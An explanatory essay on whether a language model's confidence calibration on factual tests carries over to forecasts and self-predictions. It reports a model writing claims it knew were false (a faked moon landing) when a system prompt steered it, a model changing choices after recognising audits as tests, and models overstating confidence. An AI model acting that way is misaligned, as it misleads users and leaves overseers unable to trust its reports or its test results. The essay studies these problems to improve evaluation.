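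The MASK result shows how a model can score well on factual questions and still be dishonest. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent models to write things it didn't believe when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it that way. These included claims that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. The model recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false, but went along with them partly because it judged them "low-harm".

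On a calibration test, the same model would presumably give a very low probability to the claim that the moon landing was faked, and score well. Writing a conspiracy theory on request may be closer to acting than to lying, depending on whether readers would take it as the model's own view, which a calibration test can't show either.

### From a good score to a trustworthy number

Suppose that a model is well calibrated on a large factual test, and someone concludes that when it tells a user it is 80% sure, it has about an 80% chance of being right. The argument needs these premises:

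1. On the factual test, about 80% of the answers it called 80% likely were right, and this wasn't due to luck or memorised answers.
2. It states confidence in the same way when nobody is testing it.
3. It is about as well calibrated on the user's questions as on the test questions. (This is the premise that needs transfer.)
4. Nothing in the user's conversation gives it a reason to state a number it doesn't believe.

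A good test can establish the first premise, but the second is less certain because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits used simulated situations rather than trivia, but a quiz is even easier to recognise as a test.

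Transfer is the premise with the least direct support. A user who wants to rely on a particular model's numbers needs transfer in the form of a group-level match, while a user choosing between models needs individual consistency. Even transfer between factual subjects is doubtful. Liu and colleagues cite early evidence that a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers better in some subjects than in others, even after allowing for how well the model knows each subject.

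A model that knows many facts can still be poor at judging questions without a settled answer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Claude Mythos 5.2 was very capable at reviewing the literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended, for example, to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This was a judgement about the model's advice rather than a measured ECE, but the novelty of an idea matters a lot to a researcher who asks for advice.

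The last premise is about sincerity, and MASK is better evidence for it than any calibration test. A model could satisfy the other three premises and still exaggerate its confidence when told to sell something.

### Why factual tests are still worth running

Factual tests are cheap, and a developer can run thousands of questions on every new version of a model and get the results the same day. Forecasts take so long to resolve that the model may be out of date before the results are in. For example, Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 was out by 11 November. Three-month forecasts made in September would not have resolved until December.

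Testing on recent events would be faster. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1, so events in July and August could have served as forecasting questions before the card came out. But Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, which would have ruled out most or all of those events.

A bad score on a factual test is also easier to interpret than a good one. If a model is right 83% of the time when it is 98.5% confident, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on one set of questions, users shouldn't take its confidence at face value on similar questions. This holds whether or not calibration carries over to other tasks. Many people ask chatbots factual questions, and a large, varied factual test is the right way to check calibration on those. But a good score shouldn't be used as evidence about a model's forecasts or promises without testing those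 too.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

One way to look for insincerity is to compare a model's statements with its internal state. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) note that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than written confidence does. They take this to show that what models express differs from what they represent internally.

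*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, published in July 2026, makes this comparison for forecasts. The probe described earlier, which reads confidence from a forecasting model's activations, had an ECE of 0.044 on the main test of 302 questions. The probabilities the model wrote had an ECE of 0.093. The study concludes that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

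This result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The probe and the written probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with a discrimination of about 0.76 for both. The probe's only advantage was better calibration, which it had learned from the outcomes of tens of thousands of other forecasts. Someone with a record of the model's past forecasts could probably get much of the same benefit without looking inside the model, by reading its 93% as 70% and its 75% as 44%. The calibrated probability may therefore exist only in the probe, and the model, like Julia, may be sincere but wrong about itself.

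The mathematics experiment in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* supports this reading. The researchers used the past results of a model trained for calibration to correct its written confidence, and the corrected numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143).

Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, provides better evidence of unreported knowledge. On forecasts, the probe's discrimination was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's written confidence. The probe still had a clear advantage in cases where the model hadn't already mentioned a probability in its reasoning. So the model's activations contained information about which forecasts were right that its stated confidence left out. But the model may have been unable to use that information. Similarly, a person's pulse might help predict whether their answer is right, but they aren't lying if they don't report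 it.

A gap between a model's stated confidence and the internal estimate read by a probe would be better evidence of insincerity if the model acted on the internal estimate. Suppose a model says it is 93% sure while the probe gives 70%. A bet that pays $1 if the model is right and costs $4 if it is wrong is worth taking only above 80%. If the model isn't generally risk-averse but turns down many such bets, then it isn't acting on the 93%. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment mostly acted on the numbers they stated, so they were probably sincere but overconfident.

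A close match between the model's stated probabilities and the probe's estimates wouldn't prove honesty. The researchers train the probe on whether answers turn out right, so a match mainly shows that the stated probabilities are well calibrated, and Lena's are well calibrated too. Testing the model under pressure would be more informative. If a client's demand for certainty raises the stated probability from 70% to 95% and the probe's estimate doesn't change, the model is probably exaggerating. The researchers would still have to show that the probe works on such conversations, since its error was about three times as large on questions from Al Jazeera as on the main test.

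The researchers also tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 points, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Even in these cases, the probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability, so the researchers call their probes "lie detectors".

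A model can leave out an influence because it can't identify it, so that name may be inaccurate. When the researchers planted a misleading article instead, the model relied on it and cited it in 81% of 489 questions, and relied on it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. A model trying to hide its sources would be unlikely to cite the article so often.

### A test with all three kinds of question

A better test of whether a model's confidence can be trusted would give the same version of the model factual questions, forecasts and self-predictions in the same format. For example, the questions could be whether a company's sales rose last spring, whether they will rise next spring, and whether a program the model wrote will pass a set of tests. The model would answer yes or no and give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that its answer is right. The prompt would have to define this probability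 clearly to avoid the confusion in KalshiBench. Predictions about the model's choices, such as whether it will refuse a request, would need a separate set of questions, because models have predicted their refusals much better than their programming results.

Researchers should use the same confidence scale for every type of question. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75% of the confidence ratings that models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 made the ratings more informative. A researcher who used one scale for facts and the other for forecasts might mistake the effect of the scale for evidence that calibration doesn't carry over.

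The three sets also have to be equally difficult, judging by another model's answers, and ideally each should have both easy and hard questions.

The test would need more questions than most studies have used. Suppose the true hit rate is 80% and a researcher wants to measure it to within 3 points, with 95% confidence. If the questions are independent, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.03^2} \approx 680$$

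If forecasts come in clusters of five, such as five questions about the same election, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the researcher has to multiply the sample size needed for independent forecasts by $1+(5-1)\times 0.3 = 2.2$. This gives about 1,500 forecasts, or 300 clusters.

Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. In the July study, the forecasting model's main test had 3,020 answers to only 302 questions, so the researchers rightly calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions. At an 80% hit rate, 300 independent questions would give a margin of about 4.5 percentage points, and the 100 programming tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study would give about 8.

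Comparing two kinds of question takes more data, because both hit rates are uncertain. To measure the difference to within 3 points, a researcher would need about 1,370 independent questions of each kind, or about 3,000 of each if both came in clusters like those above. But factual questions are easy to collect. With 10,000 independent ones, the factual hit rate would be almost exact, so about 1,600 clustered forecasts would be enough. The researcher would need a similar number of self-predictions if the tasks were as closely related as the forecasts, and the model would have to attempt every task.

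This would show whether one model's calibration is the same on all three kinds of question. Finding out whether a factual score can identify the model with the best-calibrated forecasts would require testing many models. Even with 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 between the two scores would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.77. The uncertainty would be greater still because several of the models would come from the same company.

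### Checking forecasts before the events

Researchers can find some of a model's forecasting errors before the outcomes are known. In a separate paper, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Paleka and colleagues test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. If a model gives each of the two candidates in an election a 60% chance of winning, at least one forecast must be wrong. A bettor who trusted both could pay 60 cents for a ticket on each candidate, collect $1 on the winner, and lose 20 cents regardless of the result. The model's average Brier score on the two questions will be 0.26, and lowering both forecasts to 50% would improve it to 0.25 whoever wins.

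A more demanding check uses three questions. Suppose a model exaggerates in the way described earlier, giving 90% when the true chance is 75%. It gives a team a 90% chance of winning its semi-final and the same chance of winning the final if it gets there. Together, these imply an 81% chance of winning the tournament. But the true chance is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, so when asked about the tournament directly, the model exaggerates this to 62%. The 19-point gap between 81% and 62% reveals an error before any matches take place.

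Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. But Wright and colleagues found no relation between coherence and calibration in people, so consistency may reflect a model's general ability more than its calibration.

Consistency checks can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. The same exaggerating model would pass the two-candidate check by giving one candidate 90% and the other 10%. A model relying on polls that have become less accurate could pass every check and still be badly overconfident about the whole election. The checks also can't show that a model is sincere, because it could pass them with a consistent set of probabilities that it doesn't believe.
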